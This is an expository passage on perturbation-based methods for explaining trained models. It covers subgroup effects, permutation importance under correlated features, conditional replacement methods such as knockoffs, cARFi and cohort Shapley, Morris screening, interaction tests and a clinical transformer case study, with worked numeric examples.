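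It is often better to describe the errors in terms of inputs before perturbing anything. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) compared two classifiers on census records from the Adult dataset and searched for a group in which their error rates differed. It found people without a PhD whose capital gains were between 2,609 and 95,725. An analyst can find such people in new data without knowing the correct answers, which is impossible with a subset defined only as "the errors".

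Finally, a subset can consist of samples close to one case of interest. This requires a measure of distance, which means deciding, for example, how many years of age count as much as a kilogram of weight. In the example network, the nearest sample to A is B, at a distance of about 1.3, while C is 4 away. Adding 1 to x1 changes the output by +1 on average over A and B. If someone records x2 in units ten times larger, its values become 0.2 and −0.2, and C becomes the nearest sample to A, at a distance of 0.4. The average change over A and its nearest neighbour is then zero, although the network still computes the same function.

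LIME, a popular explanation method, has a milder form of this problem. It generates artificial samples, gives more weight to those near the case being explained, and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. A setting called the kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Scholbeck and colleagues show an example in which a small increase in the input lowers the prediction, yet with two of the widths they tried, LIME estimated no effect or a positive one.

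One can also start from an artificial average case, as Peng and colleagues did with their average recipe. Statisticians call the result a marginal effect at the means. For the example network, the average case is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0. Raising x1 from there does not change the output, although the same step changes it in all four real samples.

### Selecting on the output

Many analyses select samples by predicted class instead, for instance to find which variables matter for the patients whom a network labels high-risk. This does not require true labels, but it chooses samples using the same quantity that the analyst will measure.

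The table shows how the predicted probability changes in a hypothetical network whose log-odds rise by exactly 1 for each unit of some variable, in every patient.

| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Change for one unit more | Change for one unit less |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | +0.072 | −0.029 |
| 0 | 0.500 | +0.231 | −0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | +0.029 | −0.072 |

Adding a unit has almost eight times as much effect on the probability at log-odds 0 as at log-odds 3. This difference comes only from the conversion to probabilities, but someone who compared high-risk patients with borderline ones might conclude that the network makes little use of the variable when its predictions are confident. The direction of the step also matters. A patient's probability has little room to rise from 95%, so subtracting a unit has more than twice the effect of adding one.

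This also makes the average effect over a true class differ from the average over the predicted class. Among 100 patients who have the disease, the network might put 80 at log-odds 3 and miss the other 20, putting them at −1. One more unit of the variable then raises the probability by 0.029 for each of the 80 and by 0.231 for each of the 20. The average is 0.070, and two-thirds of it comes from the 20 missed patients. If every patient the network labels ill is at log-odds 3, the average over the predicted class is only 0.029.

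Measuring changes in log-odds removes this distortion, but another remains when the new values come from other samples. High outputs tend to come from high inputs, and a random replacement will usually be lower. For example, suppose a network computes v + u, where v and u are each 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common, and v is replaced with a random value from the whole dataset. In samples with an output of 2, v is always 1, so the replacement lowers the output by 0.5 on average. In samples with an output of 0, it raises the output by 0.5 on average. The variable seems to have opposite effects in the two groups, although v always adds exactly its own value to the output.

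Subsets chosen by error have the same problem. Samples with large overestimates often have high outputs, so replacing almost any influential variable will tend to lower the output and reduce the error. An analyst could easily mistake each of these variables for the cause of the errors.

Selecting samples by the output can create a correlation between variables that are independent in the full data. For example, in the samples where v + u = 1, v is always 1 − u. Half of the random replacements of v then produce a combination that doesn't occur in the subset.

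Researchers can still study the patients whom a network labels high-risk. If a doctor wants to know how much a one-unit decrease would reduce the predicted risk of patients now at 95%, 0.072 is the right answer. But a difference between this figure and another group's does not show that the network treats the two groups differently.

### Letting a tree find the subsets

When nobody knows which variable separates the opposite effects, the analyst can search for it. Scholbeck and colleagues do this with a decision tree, which divides the data by a series of cut-offs. The tree predicts the change in the network's output, not the output itself or the correct answer.

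1. Choose a variable and a step size, and compute the output change for every base sample.
2. Consider every way of dividing the samples in two with a cut-off on one input variable.
3. Keep the division that makes the output changes most alike within the two parts.
4. Divide each part again in the same way, and stop when the parts would be too small or the improvement too slight.
5. Report the mean output change in each final part, along with its spread and the number of samples.

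Scholbeck and colleagues call each of these means a conditional average marginal effect. The formula is the same as for the overall average, except that S is one part of the data.

Perturbing x1 in the example network changes the output by +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 4. A cut on x1 or x3 leaves that total at 4, because each part still contains one +1 and one −1. A cut on x2 reduces it to zero, so the search cuts on x2. This identifies the interaction between x1 and x2 as well as the subsets.

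The tree splits the data only on variables that change the effect of the perturbed variable. Scholbeck and colleagues checked this by perturbing only the first variable in two formulas. One formula added a second variable to the first variable's contribution, and the other multiplied the contribution by it. The tree did not split on the second variable in the additive formula, because there it changes the output without changing the first variable's effect, but it did in the multiplicative one.

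In the bike data, the tree split the days by temperature, the same variable that the analysts had shifted. A 5 °C rise increases predicted rentals by 307 on average, but this combines an average gain of 728 on days up to about 16 °C with an average loss of 196 on warmer days, so the overall average describes neither group. The standard deviation of the effects falls from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 in the two groups, which means that this single split accounts for more than half of their variance. The effects still vary a lot within each group, so 728 is a poor guide to any particular cool day.

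Löwe and colleagues let the user choose the number of parts. Their software first grows a tree with many parts. For each pair of final parts that came from the same cut, it computes the standard deviation of the effects across both parts, then merges the pair with the lowest value. It repeats this until the requested number remains. To decide which variables to grow a tree for, they suggest listing the mean and spread of the effects for every variable. For a 1 °C rise, the mean effect is 58 rentals, but the effects for the middle half of the days range from −20 to 108, which makes temperature a good candidate.

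A second application used 4,898 Portuguese white wines and a model that predicts tasters' scores. Raising the pH by 0.3, which makes a wine less acidic, left the average predicted score almost unchanged. One cut, at 11.4% alcohol, separated weaker wines, whose predicted scores rose by 0.12, from stronger ones, whose predicted scores fell by 0.39. Scholbeck and colleagues repeated the search on 500 random selections of the data and got the same cut every time. They note that *Peeking Inside the Black Box* found a similar interaction in a small neural network trained to rate wines. This agreement between different types of model is better evidence about wine than the 500 repeats, which seem to show only that the tree is stable.

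Other methods group whole curves instead of single output changes. An earlier tool, VINE, clustered curves of similar shape and then looked for an input variable that could describe each cluster. *REPID* (2022) criticises this order and gives an example in which asking for five clusters produced groups with no clear meaning. A tree starts with the description, because cut-offs on inputs define each part. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) searches for cuts that suit several variables at once. It subtracts each curve's mean before comparing curves, so that only differences in shape count. The right tree depth depends on the purpose, because deeper trees leave less variation within each part but give the reader more parts to understand.

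A well-known weakness of trees is that they change easily when the data change, because every later cut depends on the first. Scholbeck and colleagues used a type of tree that makes a cut only if it passes a statistical test, which helps. They also point out that two trees can look quite different and still divide the samples into the same groups, so the groups need to be stable, rather than the tree itself. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) proposes an index of this stability for medical and social experiments. It is named after the Jaccard index, which divides the number of samples that two groups share by the number that belong to at least one of them. If two searches each return a group of 100 days and the groups share 80 days, the Jaccard index is 80/120, or 0.67.

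Researchers can measure exactly how a perturbation changes a network's output for every sample, so they can group samples by that change. Grouping patients by the effect of a treatment is harder. Researchers never see the same patient both with and without the treatment, so they must first estimate its effect on each patient.

Another weakness is that the search looks only one cut ahead. Suppose the effect is +1 when two other variables have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. A cut at zero on either variable leaves an equal mix of +1 and −1 on both sides, so the search may stop before making the second cut, which would separate them. Finding no subsets therefore doesn't prove that the effects are uniform.

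### Small subsets and lucky finds

Each division leaves fewer samples to average, which increases the standard error of the mean. This problem remains even in large datasets. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) searched more than 250,000 critical-care admissions for patient groups in which two models disagreed. Among the groups with heart diagnoses, only the broadest had enough patients for a clear result. A smaller group, defined by both age and heart diagnosis, had a high estimate that was too uncertain to act on.

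Searching for subgroups can also turn up differences that are due to chance. Suppose an analyst tests 20 yes-or-no variables for a difference in mean effect, and none of them is related to the effect. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fitting a tree involves trying far more than 20 divisions and keeping the one that looks best, so the reported differences tend to be too large. *Divisi* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring subgroups, reports interviews with data scientists who regularly do this kind of work. They had trouble deciding which variables should define the groups and telling whether the differences they saw were real.

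To remedy this, the analyst grows the tree on one part of the base samples, records its cut-offs, and computes the mean effects on the held-out part. The network stays the same throughout. A difference that arose by luck will usually shrink or disappear in the held-out part. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* ran this kind of check on its patient groups and found that the results in the two sets of data were highly correlated. Requiring at least 50 patients in each group gave a practical balance between stable results and keeping enough groups. That study measured model performance, so 50 is only a rough guide for output changes.

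When data is held out, neither the search for a subset nor the final averages can use every sample. Choosing the subset in advance avoids this because no search is needed. For example, if a regulator asks how a loan model treats applicants under 25, the average can include every applicant under 25 in the dataset.

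## Correlated variables and impossible inputs

Synthetic inputs made from real samples may describe things that can't exist. If a hospital's network receives each patient's sex and pregnancy status, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) also mentions people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. Other combinations are possible but very rare, such as a defendant who is the youngest in a court dataset and has the most prior arrests.

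The network returns an output for all of these inputs, but its training didn't determine what those outputs should be. In samples A to D of the example network, x3 could replace x1 without worsening the fit, so the data can't show whether the output should change when x1 moves alone. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, the data provide only a little information about such inputs.

Uncorrelated variables can have the same problem. In another dataset, x2 might equal either x1 or −x1, depending on a coin toss. The two variables would be uncorrelated, but most combinations of their values would never occur. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend checking for dependence with at least one measure that also detects non-linear relationships. They also warn that a sweep over evenly spaced values can extrapolate even when all the variables are independent. If a column contains a few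 extreme outliers, many of the grid values fall in the empty gap between them and the other samples.

Extrapolation also makes deception possible. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and others on an algorithm that makes unfair predictions for real people but can appear fair under two leading explanation methods because of its predictions on synthetic inputs.

### A ten-variable test

Even when an analyst knows the function exactly, permutation treats correlated variables as if each could change alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. A trained network brings a further error, because it only estimates the true relationship, and the estimate is worst where there are no data. Hooker and colleagues designed a test to isolate this error. The correct answer in their simulated data is

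y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + a little noise.

Each variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All are independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation is 0 in one version of the data and 0.9 in another.

The correct permutation scores are easy to calculate for a linear function. Replacing a value v with an unrelated value v′ changes the output by β(v′ − v), where β is the variable's coefficient. The mean square of this change is 2β²Var(v). Each variable here has variance 1/12, so its score is β²/6, which is 0.167 for x1 to x5. The score does not depend on the correlation between x1 and x2, so both versions of the data should produce the same ranking.

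Hooker and colleagues trained linear models, random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 samples, and repeated this 50 times. When the variables were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5. They also often ranked them above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The bias therefore requires both correlated variables and a flexible model.

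In another run, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and used between 100 and 5,000 samples. The bias disappeared in the larger datasets when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data only reduced the bias, and x1 and x2 never dropped to their correct rank.

A smaller simulation shows where the bias comes from. The target is x1 plus noise, x2 is irrelevant, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The real samples lie along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling one column scatters the inputs over the whole square. In the empty corners, a random forest can only average the targets of training samples from along the diagonal. Which samples it uses depends partly on x2, so x2 appears to matter. Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them and found that the outputs differed much more between networks away from the diagonal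 than near it. These fluctuations make a network's output change when x2 changes, which raises x2's importance score.

The bias can mislead an analyst who uses the scores to choose variables. Repeatedly dropping the lowest-scoring variable might keep two near-copies and discard a variable that predicts more. In a dataset of hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important in a random forest's permutation scores, but quite unimportant when Hooker and colleagues shuffled it and then trained a new forest. The title of an earlier version of their paper, Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (2019), sums up their advice.

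That advice is for people who want to learn about the relationship behind the data. Hooker and colleagues exclude what they call a "model audit", in which the analyst only wants to describe the trained network's behaviour.

### Shuffling only what the other variables cannot predict

Conditional replacement avoids combinations of values that don't occur in the data by drawing a new value that fits the sample's other variables. For a linear function in which the variable has coefficient β, the mean squared change in output is 2β² times the variance that remains in the variable once the others are known.

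The difficulty is making such draws. One older procedure predicts the variable from all the others and subtracts the prediction from the actual value in each sample. It then shuffles these differences, called residuals, and adds them back to the predictions. The new values can still fall outside the range of the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, solve this by transforming the data first:

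1. Convert every variable to normal scores. Each value is replaced by the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the normal score of the variable under study from the normal scores of all the others, using a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the samples.
5. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for the sample that received it.
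6. Convert the new score back to the variable's original scale, again by percentile.

For example, a patient's age might have a normal score of 1.5 when the other variables predict 1.2, which leaves a residual of 0.3. If the shuffle replaces that residual with −0.4, the new score is 0.8. This is at about the 79th percentile of a standard normal distribution, so the patient's new age is the 79th percentile of the ages in the data. Even an extremely low score gives the lowest age in the data, so the new value always stays within the observed range.

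Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new samples follow the same distribution as the real ones if that distribution is a Gaussian copula, meaning that the variables jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution after step 1. Each variable can have a distribution of any shape on its original scale, but the correlations between the normal scores must describe all the dependence between them. The residuals then have the same spread everywhere, so they can safely be exchanged between samples.

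The coin-toss example breaks this assumption. If x2 is equally likely to be x1 or −x1, the best prediction of x2 from x1 is always zero. The residual is then x2 itself, so the procedure shuffles x2 without restriction.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-variable test with 2,000 samples and 50 replications. The table shows their ground truth, the scores they calculated for the true function under conditional replacement.

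| Correlation of x1 and x2 | x1, x2 | x3, x4, x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.253 | 0.395 |

The scores of x1 and x2 fall by four-fifths because most of what each contributes can be predicted from the other. The slight rises from x3 onwards are probably numerical error, since those variables are independent of x1 and x2.

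With unrestricted shuffling at a correlation of 0.9, the random forests gave x1 and x2 inflated scores, while the linear models and neural networks stayed close to 0.167. These networks did better than the networks in Hooker and colleagues' study, perhaps because they had learned an almost perfectly linear function. They explained about 99% of the variance in fresh data, compared with 85% for the forests. For such a network, 0.167 is the correct unrestricted score. It differs from 0.033 because the two scores measure different things, not because of an extrapolation error. With the residual method, the linear models and networks came close to 0.033, while the forests' scores varied more.

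The second dataset was real: home values in the Boston area, with 506 entries and 13 input variables.

| Model | Variance explained in test data | Leading variables, unrestricted | After restricting the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with interactions | 0.92 | Share of large lots, then property tax, highway access and crime | Highway access and property tax lead |
| Neural network, two layers of seven units | 0.85 | Highway access and property tax | The same two lead, with much lower scores |
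| Random forest | 0.80 | Share of lower-status residents and number of rooms | Little change |

The damage is clearest in the linear regression. Its score for the share of large lots was about 220 with unrestricted shuffling and 0.72 with the residual method. The score for crime fell from about 95 to 0.65. Guessing the average home value every time would give a mean squared error of only 84, the variance of the home values. Shuffling a single column therefore made the model far worse than a constant guess, which suggests that some of its predictions were extreme. Borgonovo and colleagues found such predictions when they examined SHAP, a popular method that also combines values from different samples. To explain the prediction for a home worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), it had used a predicted value of −1,000.

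The findings for the neural network are less clear. Borgonovo and colleagues write that extrapolation had a low impact on it overall, and the leading variables were the same with and without the restriction. Yet they also describe the scores for highway access and property tax as inflated. The unrestricted score for highway access was about four times the score from the residual method, but it is unclear how much of that difference is due to extrapolation. In the ten-variable test, the correct score fell by a factor of five without any extrapolation error, so the fourfold fall here could have the same cause. A better check is to look for implausible predictions on the shuffled data, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the linear regression.

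### Other ways to stay near the data

A simpler remedy is to shuffle a variable only within subgroups. A tree divides the samples into groups in which the variable has roughly the same distribution. In the hospital example, shuffling pregnancy separately among women and men would create no pregnant men. Molnar and colleagues note that the scores within each group keep their simple, unrestricted meaning. But the method works only if the data divide into such groups and each group has enough samples to shuffle.

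Knockoffs are synthetic columns that reproduce the correlations among the real ones but carry no extra information about the correct answer. The analyst replaces a variable with its knockoff and measures the increase in error. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The most common type also assumes normally distributed data, so Blesch and colleagues proposed using a version for data that include categories. When Borgonovo and colleagues generated knockoffs from normal scores, they came close to the right answer in the ten-variable test. In the housing regression, however, the score for large lots was still 54.

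*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) describes cARFi, a method that replaces values using a generative model, which learns to produce new samples that resemble the data. The method first shuffles every column separately and trains a random forest to tell the real samples from the shuffled ones. It then generates new samples from the forest's final groups, or leaves, and trains another forest to tell these from the real data. This repeats until the forest does no better than chance, at which point the variables should be nearly independent within each leaf. To replace a value, cARFi favours leaves that match the sample's other variables and draws the new value from one of them.

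The minimum leaf size controls how much the replacement values can differ from the originals. In very small leaves they barely differ, so the method can miss real effects. Large leaves bring the method closer to unrestricted shuffling and cause more false alarms. In one simulation with categorical variables, cARFi performed about as well as the knockoffs designed for such data. Drawing 20 replacements per sample instead of one improved both methods, and cARFi drew them much faster.

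cARFi also lets an analyst choose which other variables the new value has to fit. In the hourly bike data, temperature lost much of its importance when its new values had to fit just the season. The workday variable kept almost all of its importance even when its new values had to fit every other variable, since the weather and the season are little help in predicting workdays.

In *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, Delicado and Peña (2019) replace a variable with its prediction from the others instead of a random draw. This is simple, and for a linear function it gives exactly half the score of conditional replacement. But the prediction can be an impossible value. In the coin-toss example, the prediction is always zero, which may be far from every real value of x2 in similar samples.

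Accumulated local effects (ALE) keep each change small, so no synthetic input is far from a real sample. The analyst divides a variable's range into narrow intervals, moves each sample to the lower and then the upper edge of its interval, and records the difference in output. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding the averages from left to right gives a curve of the variable's effect. Since the other variables stay fixed during each move, the curve shows the function's own slopes. This explains why one ALE-based score that Borgonovo and colleagues tested gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if they were uncorrelated. Another gave scores and rankings far from the true conditional ones, and its results depended on how finely they divided the range.

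Retraining after altering a variable also avoids extrapolation, because each model only makes predictions near its own training data. But shuffling before retraining can still make useless variables look useful. Hooker and colleagues added useless variables that were correlated with useful ones, then tested whether the useless ones improved the predictions. A valid test would wrongly find an improvement 5% of the time. The rate was often far higher with shuffled replacements, but close to 5% with conditional replacements. Hooker and colleagues regard conditional replacement followed by retraining as close to a gold standard. Like any method that retrains, however, it takes a lot of computation and does not describe the original network.

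Mase and colleagues go further and use no synthetic inputs. Their method, cohort Shapley, starts from the average prediction over all real samples. It then keeps only the samples that resemble the case being explained on one variable, then on another, and so on, and records how the average changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the variables, so each variable's score is its average change over all possible orders. This average is called a Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a team's gains among its members.

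The running example has three variables, each 0 or 1, and the function x1 − 2x2. When all eight combinations are equally common, the average output is −0.5, both overall and among samples with x3 = 0. When the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, the average is −0.43 overall and −0.33 among samples with x3 = 0. As a result, x3 receives a Shapley value of 0.03 when all three variables are 0, even though the function does not depend on it.

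Mase and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method can assess the importance of a variable the model does not use. They studied the importance of race in COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although race was not one of the tool's inputs. They needed only the tool's predictions, not access to the tool. The drawbacks are that someone must define when two samples are similar, and that the amount of computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of variables.

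### Fidelity to the model or to the data

These methods disagree even without estimation error. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the network computes f = x1.

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted replacement | Full effect | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | Half the effect | Half the effect |

Unrestricted replacement shows that the function depends only on x1. Conditional replacement can't change x1, because x2 determines its value, so x1 gets a score of zero even though it is the only variable the network uses. Conditional Shapley values, of which cohort Shapley is one kind, measure how much learning each variable's value changes the expected prediction. Both variables are equally informative, so they get equal scores. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) presents equal scores for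 identical variables as a strength of the method.

Researchers disagree about which of these answers should count as importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend unrestricted replacement for almost all purposes, because conditional scores confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores for managing risk, because unrestricted scores rely on inputs that never occur and can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes part of this dispute as the "indirect influence" debate, over whether a variable that cannot change the output should receive any credit.

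Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between unrestricted and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loans and ranked each applicant's variables by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked variables to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the unrestricted ranking. This is weaker evidence for the unrestricted method than it seems, because setting one variable to its average while leaving the rest alone is itself an unrestricted change. However, the effect of such changes may well be what the applicant wants to know.

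In their other case, from biology, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than unrestricted ones did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had left out. But Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit by switching to a model that shares weight among correlated genes, so part of the advantage came from compensating for an unsuitable model.

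An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model responds to postcodes should use unrestricted replacement, because a conditional score near zero could simply mean that income and address history already reveal the postcode. The auditor should also check that the effect appears for realistic inputs. Someone deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting needs conditional replacement, because a near-copy of a measurement they already have adds little. Reporting both scores is often most informative. A high unrestricted score with a low conditional one suggests that the network uses the variable but that other variables carry much the same information, though extrapolation can produce the same pattern.

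Neither score shows how much two correlated variables matter together. In the ten-variable test at a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 each score 0.167 with unrestricted replacement and 0.033 with conditional replacement. If the analyst moves the two values as a pair from one sample to another, the mean squared change is 2Var(x1 + x2), or about 0.63. This is higher than x10's score, and no combination of the separate scores shows it. Molnar and colleagues recommend jointly interpreting variables that depend on each other. Moving them as a pair also preserves the relationship between them.

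### Why neither score is the effect of a real change

Some papers call unrestricted replacement "interventional", but it intervenes only on the network's input, not on what the input measures. Suppose a network predicts bike rentals from inputs that include umbrella sales but not rain. Raising the umbrella sales input lowers the prediction, and unrestricted replacement correctly measures this effect. Conditional replacement also gives umbrella sales a high score, because they carry information that no other input has. But a discount that raised actual umbrella sales would not reduce bike rentals.

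Adding the common cause to the inputs can help. Blesch and colleagues simulated a variable C that affects both X and the answer Y, while X has no effect on Y. In a random forest that used both X and C, permutation gave X some importance, but their conditional method gave it none because it could condition on C. Conditioning can also create a misleading association. If X and Y are unrelated but both affect a third variable Z, then X helps to predict Y once Z is known, so X can receive a nonzero conditional score without affecting Y.

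A real cause can also score zero. Suppose fertiliser affects the number of fish in a lake only by increasing the plankton they eat. A network that receives both fertiliser and plankton levels can predict the number of fish from plankton alone. If it does, neither kind of replacement will show an effect of fertiliser, although banning it would reduce the plankton and so change the number of fish. Unrestricted replacement holds plankton fixed, and conditional replacement uses only fertiliser levels that fit the plankton already there. To estimate the effect of a ban, researchers need an experiment or well-founded assumptions about which variables affect which.

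## Questions the same procedure can answer

The analyst can answer many questions about the network itself with the basic loop by changing the perturbation rule, the summary of the outputs, or both. Predicting the effect of a fertiliser ban, however, takes more than a trained network.

### Which variables can be ignored

An analyst with many input variables often wants to set aside those with no noticeable effect before studying the rest. Engineers use the Morris method for this. They scale every variable from 0 to 1, restrict it to a grid of evenly spaced values, and then follow four steps.

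1. Pick a random point on the grid and run the model.
2. Move one variable by a fixed step Δ and run the model again.
3. Leave that variable at its new value, move the next one, and continue until every variable has moved once.
4. Repeat from r random starting points.

Each move gives one elementary effect, which is the output change divided by the step:

d = [f(x with one variable moved by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

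A path through p variables takes p + 1 runs, because the end of one move is the start of the next. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) summarises the r effects of each variable by μ\*, the mean of their absolute values, and σ, their standard deviation. If both are near zero, the variable can probably be ignored. A large μ\* with a small σ means the effect is about the same everywhere, so it is linear and doesn't depend on the other variables. A large σ means the effect varies, either because the response is curved or because the variable interacts with another, but the method doesn't show which.

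In the example network, a step of +1 gives x1 a score of 1 on both μ\* and σ but gives x2 zero on both, so an analyst would wrongly discard x2. A larger step avoids this mistake. On a four-value grid from −2 to 2, a step of two-thirds of the range moves x2 from −2 to 0.67, which raises the output from −1 to 0.67 when x1 is 1.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried the method on a model of stress in a deforming metal, with ten uncertain inputs. They used 44 runs, enough for four paths. Input 6 had a high mean and a high spread, input 3 came next, and input 7 had a fairly high mean. A much more thorough analysis with two million runs ranked the same three inputs highest. The test was fairly easy, since input 6 alone accounted for about 70% of the variation in the output.

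The main advantage of the Morris method is that it needs few model runs. For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a full variance analysis takes 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. This matters less for a small trained network, which can process thousands of samples in a second. The analyst can then start from real samples instead of grid points and interpret μ\* and σ in the same way.

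### The direction and shape of an effect

A sweep shows whether the output rises steadily, levels off or peaks, which a mean and a spread don't. It produces a response curve for each base sample, and the average of these curves is the partial dependence curve.

The slope of a curve gives the direction of the effect, and a bend shows where the effect changes. If the network's output is the sum of one part that depends only on the swept variable and another that depends only on the other variables, the individual curves are parallel and differ only in height. Curves that are not parallel therefore show that the swept variable interacts with at least one other variable.

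Suppose we sweep x1 from −3 to 3 in the example network. With x2 = 2, the curve is flat at −2 until x1 reaches −2, climbs to 2 at x1 = 2, then stays flat. With x2 = −2, the curve is the mirror image, so the average of the two is flat. To find where the slopes of the curves differ, we can calculate their standard deviation at each grid value. It is 1 between −2 and 2, where one curve rises and the other falls, and 0 outside that range. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* plots this standard deviation underneath the curves and uses it to find the narrow band of interactions near c = 0 described earlier, which did not show up in the flat average curve for c.

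### Whether two variables interact

Non-parallel curves show that a variable interacts with something, but not with what. To test a particular pair, the analyst changes each variable alone and then both together, and calculates the second difference:

f(both changed) − f(only the first changed) − f(only the second changed) + f(neither changed).

If the two effects simply add up, the result is zero. The table starts from sample B of the example network, adds 1 to x1 and changes x2 from 2 to −2.

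| Change | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | −2 |

From a baseline output of 1, raising x1 adds 1 and flipping x2 subtracts 2. If the effects added up, making both changes would give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but the output is −2. The second difference, −2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = −2, measures this gap.

Starting from sample D and flipping x2 the other way gives +2, which would cancel the −2 in an average. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) avoids this by averaging absolute values over many pairs of a sample and a reference, where the reference supplies the new values for both variables. The size of the change matters here too. If we add 1 to x2 at sample B instead of flipping it, the second difference is zero.

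The result also depends on the output scale. Suppose two variables each add 1 to a patient's log-odds, starting from 0. The second difference is zero on the log-odds scale. The probabilities are 0.500 at the start, 0.731 after either change and 0.881 after both, so the second difference in probability is −0.081. An analyst who finds an interaction between two risk factors in the probabilities should check whether it also appears on the log-odds scale.

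Whether two variables interact may depend on a third. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) therefore computes the second difference twice, once with the other variables at the sample's own values and once with them at reference values. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if x1 interacts with x2, and x2 with x3, all three go into one group. This avoids testing every set of three or more variables, since an interaction among three variables implies interactions between the pairs within it. The method can still miss interactions that appear only when some of the other variables have the sample's values and the rest have reference values.

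A nonzero second difference shows that the network has learned an interaction, but that interaction may not exist in the world. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* criticises earlier tests for treating such learned interactions as real and proposes a test to guard against them.

### Changing pairs of variables in cancer patients

*Pretrained transformers applied to clinical studies improve predictions of treatment efficacy* (Arango-Argoty, Kipkogei and colleagues, 2025) describes changing a medical network's inputs one at a time and in pairs. The network, called the Clinical Transformer, predicts a survival score for cancer patients. One version was trained on 1,479 patients who had received immunotherapy, each described by 17 variables. The researchers gave each variable in turn ten values spread across its distribution in the training data, and gave each pair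 of variables 50 random pairs of values drawn from the same data. This takes 170 runs per patient for the single changes and 6,800 for the 136 pairs.

For each patient, they kept the highest survival score that any change produced, rather than computing second differences. They then used a statistical test to compare these highest scores with the patients' original scores, and counted a pair of variables as interacting if its result was more significant than that of either variable alone. The strongest interaction was between the number of mutations in the tumour and the ratio of two types of white blood cell, a marker of inflammation.

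This criterion can indicate an interaction where there is none. Suppose the score were v + u, with both variables at 0 and able to rise to 1. Changing either one gives a highest score of 1, and changing both gives 2, so the pair would look stronger than either variable alone even though the second difference is zero. Fifty draws can also give more chances of a high score than ten. The analysis is still useful for finding how far the predicted survival could rise if two measurements changed together.

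Arango-Argoty and colleagues also measured the difference between each patient's lowest and highest scores, and split the patients at the median into a "variant" and an "invariant" group. In the variant group, albumin, haemoglobin and platelets tended to be in the normal range, while the invariant group was generally in poorer health. A median split always produces two equal groups, however similar the patients are, so the existence of two groups is not a finding, and the differences in health between them are more informative.

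In a second experiment, the researchers raised a measure of T-cell activity in data from melanoma patients who had not received immunotherapy, to imitate part of the treatment's effect. They took the eight gene signatures that best separated patients whose predicted survival improved from the others, and checked them in three groups of patients who had received the treatment. Several signatures had the same direction of association with survival in all three groups. For example, patients with high levels of the signature for effector immune cells, which attack tumours, died at 0.53, 0.53 and 0.35 times the rate of those with low levels. However, the survival differences were not statistically significant. Arango-Argoty and colleagues warn that the perturbations may produce "hallucinations" and that the results must be confirmed with independent data.

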